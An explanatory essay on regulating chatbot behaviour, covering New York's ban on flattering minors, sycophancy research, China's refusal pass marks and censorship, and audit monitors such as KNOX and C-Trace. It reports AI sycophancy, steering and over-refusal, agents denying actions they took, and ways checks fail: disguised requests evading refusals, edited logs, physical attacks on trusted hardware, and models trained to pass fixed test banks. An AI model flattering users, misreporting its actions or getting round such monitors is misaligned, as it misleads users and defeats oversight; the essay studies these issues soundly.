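The test misjudges some ordinary sentences. It flags "Well done for finishing a whole story" because that praise would fit any plot, although most teachers would say it. "Your night light is cleverer than anything in Harry Potter" is plainly flattery, but it passes because it would only fit a story with the night light in it. Also asking whether a fair-minded teacher would agree with the praise would catch the second sentence, but that requires the judgment the test was meant to avoid.

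A chatbot may also praise a child for something other than her work. Brinsa gives another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". The child may have just said that someone is hurting her, and praise for speaking up could help her speak up again. The sentence could still count as flattery, and "proud" also suggests a human emotion, which clause (a) forbids. "Telling someone was the right thing to do" is safer and gives nearly the same encouragement.

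Accuracy may not be a defence either. In *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, Popular AI (2026) asks whether it would be illegal for a chatbot to say "That's a smart question". The law's text doesn't make this clear, even for cases where the question was smart.

### How well people and models notice flattery

Sycophancy includes agreeing with whatever the user believes, as well as praise. Myra Cheng and colleagues measured this in *ELEPHANT* (2025) by giving language models the same moral conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. Either reply might look like reasonable support on its own, so detecting the sycophancy requires comparing the two, which a filter on live conversations cannot do.

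People also have trouble noticing sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., preprint 2025, *Science* 2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model rated it about as objective as others rated a less agreeable one. They also trusted it more, so user complaints are a poor way to detect sycophancy.

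OpenAI failed to catch sycophancy in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), its automated evaluations and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

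These results mostly concern adults, and none gives the error rate of a filter for praise of children's work. An operator would have to collect its own examples and have several people, such as teachers, label them. If the teachers disagreed on a third of the replies, a filter trained on their labels could not be used to determine which of those replies the law forbids.

### The cost of a single slip

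The attorney general enforces the law. She can ask a court to stop a violation and to order restitution, damages and the surrender of profits, along with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The court can also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data", which could mean a provider's whole model. Her office must run a website for complaints. The January version would also have let injured users sue, with punitive damages, but the final version has no such provision.

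The law does not define "violation", and Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a single unexpected output is enough. The law bans providing "design features", which suggests something a company built rather than a single output. But a feature counts as unsafe if it generates a listed output "at any point" in an interaction.

Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies to minors in New York, and 0.1% of them are flattering.

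| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each flattering reply | 1,000 | $25,000,000 |
| Each child who received one, if there were 400 | 400 | $10,000,000 |
| The feature itself | 1 | $25,000 |

A court could award much less than the maximum. Still, every available constraint on flattery is soft, so an operator of any size should expect some flattering outputs to get through and has good reason to want this question answered. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, mostly requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, backed by independent audits. That standard suits soft constraints better because a company can meet it without preventing every harmful output.

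### What other states require

New York already had a 2025 law on AI companions, and eleven other states had passed similar laws by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares all twelve. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the rest take effect in 2027.

| Subject | Usual rule | Stricter versions |
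|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI system | Washington requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, to users of any age |
| Crisis protocol | All twelve require a way to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation for repeated or severe signs |
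| Claims to be a professional | Several forbid a chatbot to pose as a mental health professional | Colorado's covers other professions, including lawyers and dietitians |

A harness can enforce the usual disclosure rule exactly by displaying a fixed notice that the model does not control. Crisis detection is statistical, so it will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm interrupts a teenager writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, while a missed sign could lead to a death, so a deployer should accept many more false alarms here than in a filter for marketing.

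The penalties also differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives a maximum penalty of $15,000 per day for breaches of New York's 2025 law. A daily maximum limits the penalty when a chatbot makes the same mistake a thousand times in an afternoon, which a per-violation penalty might not do.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act goes further than a ban on posing as a therapist. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Licensed therapists may use AI for support work such as scheduling and notes, and for drafting treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations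 with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

A chatbot might tell a depressed user "I'm not a therapist" and then take her through six weeks of exercises for depression. This would obey a rule against posing as a professional but probably break the Illinois law, which covers the service itself as well as how it is described. The disclaimer therefore helps as little as it does under the UK's definition of investment advice. Compliance with the Illinois rule is also much harder to check. A filter can find most claims to hold a licence in a single reply, but it has to follow a long conversation to tell therapy from comfort, and the Act permits peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

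New York may adopt something in between. In February 2026, its Senate technology committee passed S7263, a bill against AI impersonating licensed professionals. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the sponsors want to ensure that only licensed humans give professional advice. Clause (b) of the October law already bans chatbots from implying any professional relationship with minors, which might rule out phrases like "as your tutor".

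### One chatbot for many states

A company can apply every state's prohibitions to all users, which is simple and requires no information about where they are. But each state's restrictions then also apply to people in other states. For example, a New York law would stop an adult in Texas who had not proved her age from asking the chatbot for its opinion.

Alternatively, the harness can select the constraints by place and age. Twelve states and the rest of the country, each with users who are minors, adults or of unknown age, make up to 39 combinations to test. The harness also has to detect the user's location, because New York's law depends on where the user physically is. A child who takes the train from New Jersey to Manhattan becomes covered by New York's list of twelve banned behaviours during the trip. The number of combinations will probably grow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's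 *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

Applying the strictest rule everywhere works only if the states' rules don't conflict, and their rules on memory may. Oregon requires further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred her to help. If she expresses them on Monday and again on Thursday, the chatbot has to remember Monday's conversation to recognise the repetition. New York's clause (f) seems to forbid using Monday's disclosure if she is a minor. A company that turned off memory nationwide to satisfy New York could therefore fail to intervene when a child in Oregon needs help. A narrow record of crisis referrals, which the harness used only in states that allow it, would be better than turning memory off everywhere or leaving it on everywhere.

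### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that the terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories leave unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The technology trade association CCIA (2026), which asked Hochul to veto the bill, warned that the ban on encouraging users "to self-isolate" could cover basic public health advice.

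A judge would probably not read the phrase as banning advice to stay home with measles, because it appears between secrecy and avoiding help and evidently concerns withdrawal from other people. A filter won't account for that purpose unless someone designs it to. The objection is therefore stronger as a prediction about over-refusal than as an account of the law, since a company facing $25,000 per violation may well block the advice anyway.

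CCIA also expects the law to eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing and special education tools that use emotion to motivate learners. That overstates the effect, because a tutor can still adapt to mistakes made in the last hour and praise a correct step without claiming to be proud. But the law seems to prohibit a tutor from remembering from last week that a child has dyslexia, even though that memory is useful to the child.

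Adults may also have to prove their age before using a chatbot that expresses opinions or has a long memory for personal matters. The law limits the harm to privacy by allowing a choice of methods and requiring deletion of the data, but the checks are still inconvenient. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written against an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council of New York State raised privacy and constitutional concerns and asked the state to give its 2025 law time to work first.

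The sponsors replied mainly by pointing to the harm. Assemblymember Alex Bores cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT's conversations with him led to his suicide. Bores said that lawmakers could no longer tell parents they weren't taking children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. This argument strongly supports the clauses on self-harm, secrecy and perhaps simulated friendship, but it does little to explain why a chatbot should not tell a child which of two book titles it prefers. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. The attorney general could answer some of the complaints about vagueness in her regulations.

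Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that the vague wording also raises First Amendment concerns, Brinsa reports. Bot Mutiny had found no court decision on the law by 30 October, but earlier cases suggest how the argument might go. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because a state has no general power to restrict the ideas that children encounter. This ruling helps opponents of the clause on opinions. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld age checks for websites with sexual material, even though they burden adults. This ruling supports New York on clause (l), but much less on flattery, because no court has treated flattery as obscene.

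In both cases, the court assumed that the material was speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Other courts need not follow her, but New York can also argue that it regulates a product's design rather than its ideas. That argument seems strongest for memory and engagement, and weakest for personal opinions, where the design feature consists of little more than the words themselves.

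If a court strikes down one clause, the law's severability provision keeps the rest in force. An operator should therefore build each of the twelve prohibitions as a constraint it can switch off separately. A single model trained to be "safe for minors in New York" would still avoid giving opinions after a court had struck down the ban on them.

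## China's numerical pass marks for forbidden outputs

China's standards bodies have set numerical limits on how often a chatbot may fail. Under the current national standard, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a sample of permitted ones. New York's law, by contrast, leaves open whether a single flattering reply counts as a violation.

### Which rules are binding

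The prohibitions come from China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 bans "fake and harmful information" and content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also covers discrimination, privacy, reputation and intellectual property.

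The Measures contain no pass mark. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities, even if the model passed every test. The pass marks affect whether a service may launch, but meeting them doesn't make the remaining failures lawful.

Article 17 connects the prohibitions to testing by requiring a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required an assessment from every provider serving the public.

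In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, specified what the assessment should contain in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. This is a technical document, not a law, but it tells providers to submit an assessment based on it when they file. The State Administration for Market Regulation followed with a national standard of the same title (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. A catalogue entry lists it as "recommended", so it does not bind providers by itself. The standard's introduction states that it supports filing and registration, which gives it most of its practical force.

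### The numbers

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of what it calls socialist core values, including subversion, separatism and obscenity, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A company prepares a keyword library and three banks of test questions, then draws random samples from the banks.

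| Material | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000, with 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination | – | – |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000, with 50 for each of those 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks |
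| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with 20 for each of the 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with 20 for each of 13 topics | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The company should update the keywords every week, and the questions on generated content and refusals every month.

The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it. A provider therefore can't reach it by adding an external filter and has to build most of the constraint into the model, usually through training. The standard separately requires software that detects forbidden user inputs. None of the tests covers tool calls, so a language agent could pass them all and still take a prohibited action.

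The marks also average over the risks, so a model can pass despite failing completely on one of them. Suppose a company writes only the minimum of 50 questions each on terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence and obscenity, which together make up 7.5% of 2,000 questions. A model that produced forbidden content for all 150 and was perfect otherwise would score about 92.5% and pass. Similarly, a model that answered all 20 forbidden questions about terrorism and refused the other 480 would score 96%. A separate mark for each risk would prevent this, although each risk would then need many more questions.

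### What changed between versions

The marks of 90%, 95% and 5% were already in an October 2023 draft translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their status and the procedure around them have since changed.

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% mark for generated content | Requirement | Requirement |
| 95% and 5% marks for refusals | Requirements | In an appendix of reference methods |
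| Sizes of the library and banks | Recommendations | In the same appendix |
| Checks of generated content | Three: people, keywords and a classifier | Two: people and software |
| Coverage | No rule on languages or media | Every language and medium the service supports |
| Suspending a user | After three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day | After a number that the provider sets and announces |

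The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) put all three marks in the appendix. The final version moved the 90% mark back into the main text. The refusal rule that remains in the main text sets no numerical mark. It requires a model to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and those obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

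### What registration requires in practice

Companies seem to need far more questions than the documents suggest. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in July 2024 that the regulator asks for 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers are safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will refuse. The number of refusal questions is at least ten times the minimum in the standard.

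The company's own results are only part of the process. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the process based on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The company gives the provincial internet regulator its self-assessment, keyword list, test questions and test accounts. Officials, or possibly contractors, then question the model themselves, and the company may have to fine-tune it several times before they are satisfied. One lawyer said it is not really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again.

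Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. For public chatbots it looks more like licensing, since officials can keep a service offline until they approve of its answers. But the lawyers gave conflicting accounts on some points and described a procedure that kept changing.

Companies that call an already filed model through its API only have to register their application with the local regulator, instead of completing the full filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The administration publishes no figures for services that gave up or are still trying, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the test is to pass.

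### What a score of 95% means

Suppose a company tests its model on 500 forbidden questions and the model refuses exactly 475.

```
failures allowed = 5% × 500 = 25
standard error   = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.97 points
95% interval     ≈ 95% ± 1.96 × 0.97 ≈ 93.1% to 96.9%
```

If the 500 questions are a random sample from a much larger set, 475 refusals are consistent with a true refusal rate of roughly 93% to 97% on that set. With the minimum sample of 300, a model can fail 15 questions and still pass, and the range widens to between 92.5% and 97.5%. A model that refuses 93% of a large bank would pass a 300-question test about one time in ten, and the test instructions don't forbid drawing a new sample after a failure. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is above 95%, a regulator could allow only 16 failures in 500 instead of 25.

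The calculation accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It cannot be used to estimate the refusal rate for real users, because their questions are not drawn from the bank. Suppose users ask 10,000 forbidden questions. The model refuses 95% of the 8,000 that resemble the test questions, but only 60% of the other 2,000, which are disguised, perhaps as requests for fiction. It then answers 400 + 800 = 1,200 forbidden questions, so its refusal rate in use is 88%, well outside the range estimated from the test.

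Training can widen this gap. The standard suggests improving the model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, but does not require separate questions for the final assessment. A model trained on the test questions may do much worse on new wordings. Monthly updates help if the new questions come from what users ask. A very large bank also makes memorisation harder. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a state-backed safety benchmark with 400,000 Chinese prompts.

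### Where the refusals come from

Researchers can narrow down where a constraint is applied by comparing a downloadable model with the hosted service. If only the hosted service refuses, the cause is probably a filter or an instruction, as with the names that ChatGPT would not print. If a downloaded copy refuses too, the refusal probably comes from the model's weights.

*R1dacted* (2025) found that the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 has built-in refusals on topics that comparable Western models would discuss. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship carries over to models distilled from R1, which learned by imitating its answers, so it can't come only from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

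An audit of DeepSeek's hosted service, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), found 12 topics that the server blocked. It returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and an empty reply for the other eight. On other topics the model replied but suppressed information, mostly where the prompt criticised the leadership or called for collective action. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned server errors on sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter stops the prompt before it reaches the model.

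Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked twenty models about companies' annual reports. Political filters in the Chinese models blocked legitimate questions in 0.08% of attempts. The refusals depended as much on the route by which a question reached the model as on the model itself. A foreign company that runs a downloaded model avoids the provider's filters but keeps any refusals in the weights, including some that its own country's law does not require.

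The most detailed evidence about what triggers refusals comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests set in China, and this held among downloadable models too. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

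This pattern resembles censorship on Chinese social media, which earlier research found targets collective action more than criticism. But the models were cruder, because they refused some plain criticism even though they could distinguish it from organising. The strictest models were also not the hardest to get around. Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused these differences, because a model's country of origin also affects its training data and design.

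### What a refusal rate misses

The standard does not define a refusal, and refusals can be hard to count. Liu and colleagues found that models questioned in Chinese deflected more often than they openly refused. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Qwen and DeepSeek refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but noted that some apparent refusals only meant that the model did not know the person.

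A model can also comply without refusing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) measured both refusal and steering, which means slanting answers towards an official account. Qwen3.5-9B refused none of the 16 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, but its answers received the maximum steering score. Such a model could meet the 5% limit on refusing permitted questions while telling users very little. The limit measures only whether the model answers, so a separate test would be needed to check whether its answers are accurate and complete.

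### The method and its use

Pairing the question banks is a good idea whatever one thinks of the prohibitions, because a model that refuses everything scores 100% on the forbidden questions but fails the permitted ones. The permitted questions must also come close to the forbidden subjects, with topics including China's political system, beliefs, history, national heroes, gender and health, so a model can't pass by avoiding every question about politics.

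Numerical pass marks also give a company a target to meet before launch. The UK's FCA could publish 500 requests that call for a personal recommendation and 500 that call only for general information, and set a limit for each kind of mistake. Someone would still have to decide which group each request belongs in. That decision involves all the open texture of the law, and a 95% pass mark makes it look more precise than it is.

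In China, political censorship enters through that decision. The listed risks include harming the national image and undermining social stability, which can cover peaceful criticism as well as incitement to violence. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, roughly half the questions companies prepare for refusal concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Once officials accept a critical question as forbidden, refusing it counts as a success, so the limit on over-refusal does not protect the person who asked it.

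The effects can also reach users abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a test of three hosted Chinese chatbots with accounts set to New York and simplified Chinese. When asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule or the current leaders, the chatbots repeated official rhetoric word for word.

The 5% limit on refusals may keep companies worried about punishment from refusing even more, since a provider has more to fear from one forbidden answer than from many needless refusals. But the limit reduces only the refusals that the state considers needless. A government that wanted to use the same method without suppressing criticism would have to keep lawful political speech in the permitted bank and publish enough of both banks for outsiders to check.

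## What a company can show an auditor

China's pass marks measure how a model answers test questions, mostly before launch. An auditor who visits a bank a year later also wants to know whether the bank understood the law and what its agent did with real customers. No single document can show all of this. A good test result doesn't show whether the constraint was active on a given day. A complete log can show that, but not whether the constraint applied the right rule.

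The table takes the rule on direct marketing as an example.

| What the company wants to show | Evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It translated the rule correctly | The coded rule beside Article 21(3), a lawyer's approval, and a test case for each condition | Whether a court would read the law the same way |
| The constraint worked in tests | Results for customers who had objected and customers who hadn't | How it handles messages unlike those in the test |
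| The constraint ran on a given occasion | A log entry with the message, the list that the software checked and the verdict | Whether the verdict was right |
| The company found and fixed its failures | Reports of leaks, the resulting changes, and new tests | Leaks that nobody noticed |

The log has to include the agent's actions as well as its conversations, since agents sometimes deny actions they have just taken. The company under audit writes the log and could edit it, which weakens it as evidence.

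### How KNOX records a run

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system that makes such editing detectable. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies test AI systems before selling them. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox and the authority to give written proof of what took place there. Article 78 protects the company's trade secrets. The regulator therefore needs evidence that it can check without seeing the model's weights.

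KNOX runs the agent in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that hides code and data from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of which code it loaded.

1. A planner model reads the request and writes down the exact sequence of tool calls it expects.
2. KNOX turns the plan into a manifest, which also lists the operating-system functions the tools need, the conditions for stopping, and whether the GDPR or HIPAA applies.
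3. A second model, the executor, proposes the calls one at a time. Only the executor reads outside material, which could contain an attacker's instructions.
4. A monitor checks each call against four guards and blocks any call that fails.
5. The monitor records every call, check and result, including the blocked calls.
6. The hardware signs a summary of the record, which any number of regulators can then check separately.

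Some of the guards compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text, and changing a single letter of the text changes the hash.

| Guard | What it checks | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Whether the call, with all its fields, is the next one in the plan | Compares two hashes |
| System calls | Whether a tool uses only the files and operating-system functions that the task needs | Compares them with a list |
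| Stop | Whether the run has reached a time limit, a resource limit or a stop signal | Tests a condition |
| Regulation | Whether a disclosure complies with the GDPR or HIPAA | Asks a language model |

The trajectory guard also blocks harmless calls that the planner didn't foresee. Duddu and colleagues accept this drawback in a sandbox, but a bank might not in daily use.

The guard on system calls requires support from the operating system because the monitor detects a call to a tool but not what the tool does internally. In a test with 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the forbidden operations. Adding filters in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, prevented all of them.

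### Chained hashes and the hardware signature

KNOX links the records of a run by including each hash in the next one:

```
m_i = H(record i)
c_i = H(c_(i−1), i, m_i)
```

Here H is the hash function and c_i is the value of the chain after record i. Suppose three records show that the agent read the lab results, that the monitor found sending them to a marketing firm would breach HIPAA, and that it blocked the call. If somebody later changes the second record to "compliant", m_2, c_2 and c_3 all change. Deleting or reordering records also changes the final value. When several agents work in parallel, another hash covers how the run branches, so nobody can remove one agent's part unnoticed.

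With the chain alone, a forger could alter the second record and recompute everything after it. To prevent this, the trusted environment signs the final value with a key that the hardware certifies, and the forger can't produce a valid signature for a different value. An auditor recomputes the chain from the records, compares the result with the signed value, and checks the hash of the model's weights against that of the model the company claims to have used.

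This is strong evidence about one run, but it does not show that the company handed over the records of every run. An auditor should therefore compare the number of records with an independent count, perhaps from the insurer that received the messages. The signature also doesn't directly prove that the kernel filters were installed, a gap that Duddu and colleagues leave for future work.

A more serious problem is that KNOX assumes nobody attacks the machine physically, but the company under audit may well own it. Researchers have recently extracted secrets from such environments by attaching devices to the computer's memory. Duddu and colleagues say KNOX's guarantees would apply once manufacturers have built defences against these attacks.

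### A signed verdict can still be wrong

The regulation guard describes each disclosure by the five facts of contextual integrity and uses a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to classify it under the law as "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". A person has to check the disclosures classified as "not applicable". The signature proves that this model returned this verdict on this disclosure, but the verdict may still be wrong.

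Duddu and colleagues tested the guard with 75 lawful and 75 unlawful disclosures, which differed only in whether the law permitted the recipient and whether the person had consented. They used three models in turn as the executor.

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

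With Gemma, nearly one in five unlawful disclosures got through, and the record of each would carry a valid signature. The percentages cover only the cases in which the executor tried to send the data, so some may be based on far fewer than 75 cases. The other guards made no mistakes, as expected of exact comparisons, but all the tools were simulated.

Recording and signing added less than 1% to the running time. That figure excludes the judging model's running time and the overhead of protected hardware, which earlier studies reported as under 7%.

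The better of Duddu and colleagues' two suggestions is that a regulator could test the judging model on its own set of disclosures. The hash of the weights then shows whether the model that passed the test is the one that ran. They also suggest that a regulator could approve an agent if the share of blocked actions stays below a threshold. This would be a poor measure on its own, because a judge that approved everything would block nothing.

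### Leaving the verdict to code

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that uses code to determine compliance. It enforces four GDPR principles by blocking the use of data without legally required consent, the use of data for an undeclared purpose, the collection of unnecessary data, and the disclosure of a person's data after they have asked for its erasure.

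Consent and erasure rules both depend on earlier events. If a customer writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign her up, C-Trace still blocks the marketing email unless the company's own opt-in system has recorded her consent.

The code still relies on another program, the extractor, to identify the data in each message. The extractor labels messages and tool calls with categories such as "email" or "health", and its mistakes carry over into the code's verdicts.

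C-Trace also provides evidence that its programmers translated their rules consistently. They wrote the rules in Python, which runs with the agent, and in Rego, a policy language that lets an auditor repeat the checks on a stored log with standard software. They also wrote them in a logic for statements about time. The Python version agreed with the Rego version on all 720 test runs and with the logic version on all 400 runs used for that comparison.

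This agreement makes a coding error less likely, but all three versions could share a misreading of the GDPR. Kahani and colleagues therefore gave a language model the text of the GDPR's articles and asked it about 251 violations that their scoring program had found. The model agreed on 88% of them overall, including all of those about erasure but only 71% of those about consent. They attribute the difference to real ambiguity about when a company needs consent to reuse a support channel for another purpose. An auditor should ask to see a lawyer's answer to that question.

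The main experiment simulated a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini with instructions never to refuse. Without a monitor, 1,033 of 1,600 attack conversations led to a violation. Microsoft's Presidio, a filter that recognises personal data, let through nearly all the consent violations because it doesn't track what happened earlier.

With perfect labels, C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarms in 400 legitimate conversations. When Kahani and colleagues deleted 10% of the labels at random, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the service and the principle. With half the labels missing, up to 60% got through. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate caused false alarms in up to 16% of legitimate conversations.

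| | KNOX | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|
| What gives the legal verdict | A language model | Code |
| Where errors are most likely | The verdict | The labels |
| Protection of the log | Chained hashes and a hardware signature | A file that the software only adds to |
| Repeating the legal check | The auditor has to ask a model again | The auditor can run the Rego rules |

A company could run C-Trace's rules in KNOX's protected environment. The auditor would then have a log that is hard to forge and verdicts she could reproduce, though she would still need to test the extractor.

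### What a clean test proves

Suppose a bank tests its agent 3,000 times and finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not turn up in 3,000 attempts. The usual way to limit it is to find the rate p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%
```

The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper bound.

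| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks in a million similar replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bank that sends a million replies a year could thus pass the test with no leaks in 3,000 trials and still leak 1,000 times a year. If the law treats every leak as a breach, a clean result gives only limited assurance of compliance.

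The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the bank wrote 100 questions and had a model paraphrase each one 30 times, the agent might treat all 30 versions alike. The test would then provide only about 100 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 3%.

C-Trace missed none of 1,033 violations, which would put its miss rate below 0.3% if the violations were independent. They weren't, because half of the attacks came from rewording a handful of requests and the other half reused 32 published prompts for each principle. Kahani and colleagues also point out that, with perfect labels, the code was bound to catch the violations. The result mainly shows that the code has no obvious bugs, so a deployer learns more from the tests with faulty labels.

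The word "similar" in the table matters just as much, because a bank's agent has its own instructions, tools and customers, none of which a public benchmark includes. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of agents that make payments, notes that a score on hostile prompts shows which model is safer but is no longer valid once the provider retrains the model. The score also doesn't measure how much risk remains after a deployer chooses the safest model. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) similarly limits its readiness score to the scope and evidence that the testers examined.

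A random sample of real replies avoids much of this problem. If reviewers read 3,000 of last month's replies and find no leaks, the 0.1% bound applies to last month's traffic. This bound holds only if the reviewers recognise every leak. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to about 0.125%.

### When the list of failures is empty

An empty list of failures may mean that the agent never failed or that nobody checked, as happened with the broken "unsubscribe" link at the telephone company OTE.

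A company can test its monitoring by planting violations. Suppose a compliance team creates 50 violations on test accounts, and the staff who monitor the agent find 40 of them, along with eight real violations. If the staff find real violations at the same 80% rate, there were probably about ten in total. Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, so ten could be too low.

The auditor should see the cause of each real failure, the number of customers affected, the change to the software, and the results of a search of older logs for the same mistake. The company also needs to test the repair on new cases because, as with China's question banks, a model can learn to pass a fixed set of questions. One leak in 3,000 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.16% on the leak rate. If the bank corrects that leak and the agent then passes the same 3,000 questions, the bank still can't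 claim an upper bound of 0.1%, because it has changed the agent to fit the test.

### What authorities ask for

American bank regulators' guidance on checking models excludes language agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance in April. It covers validation before first use, comparison of a model's outputs with later outcomes, and continued monitoring. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but regulators still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for these systems.

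The guidance also excludes deterministic rule-based software, which probably includes a tool-call gate. But it covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it may apply to a small classifier that filters an agent's replies. A large bank could then have guidance for validating the filter but not the agent.

SR 26-2 is not binding. The Federal Reserve says supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, though they may act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the agencies promised to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

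The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that only answers questions about accounts would usually fall outside those uses, so its bank could comply with the Act without keeping such logs.

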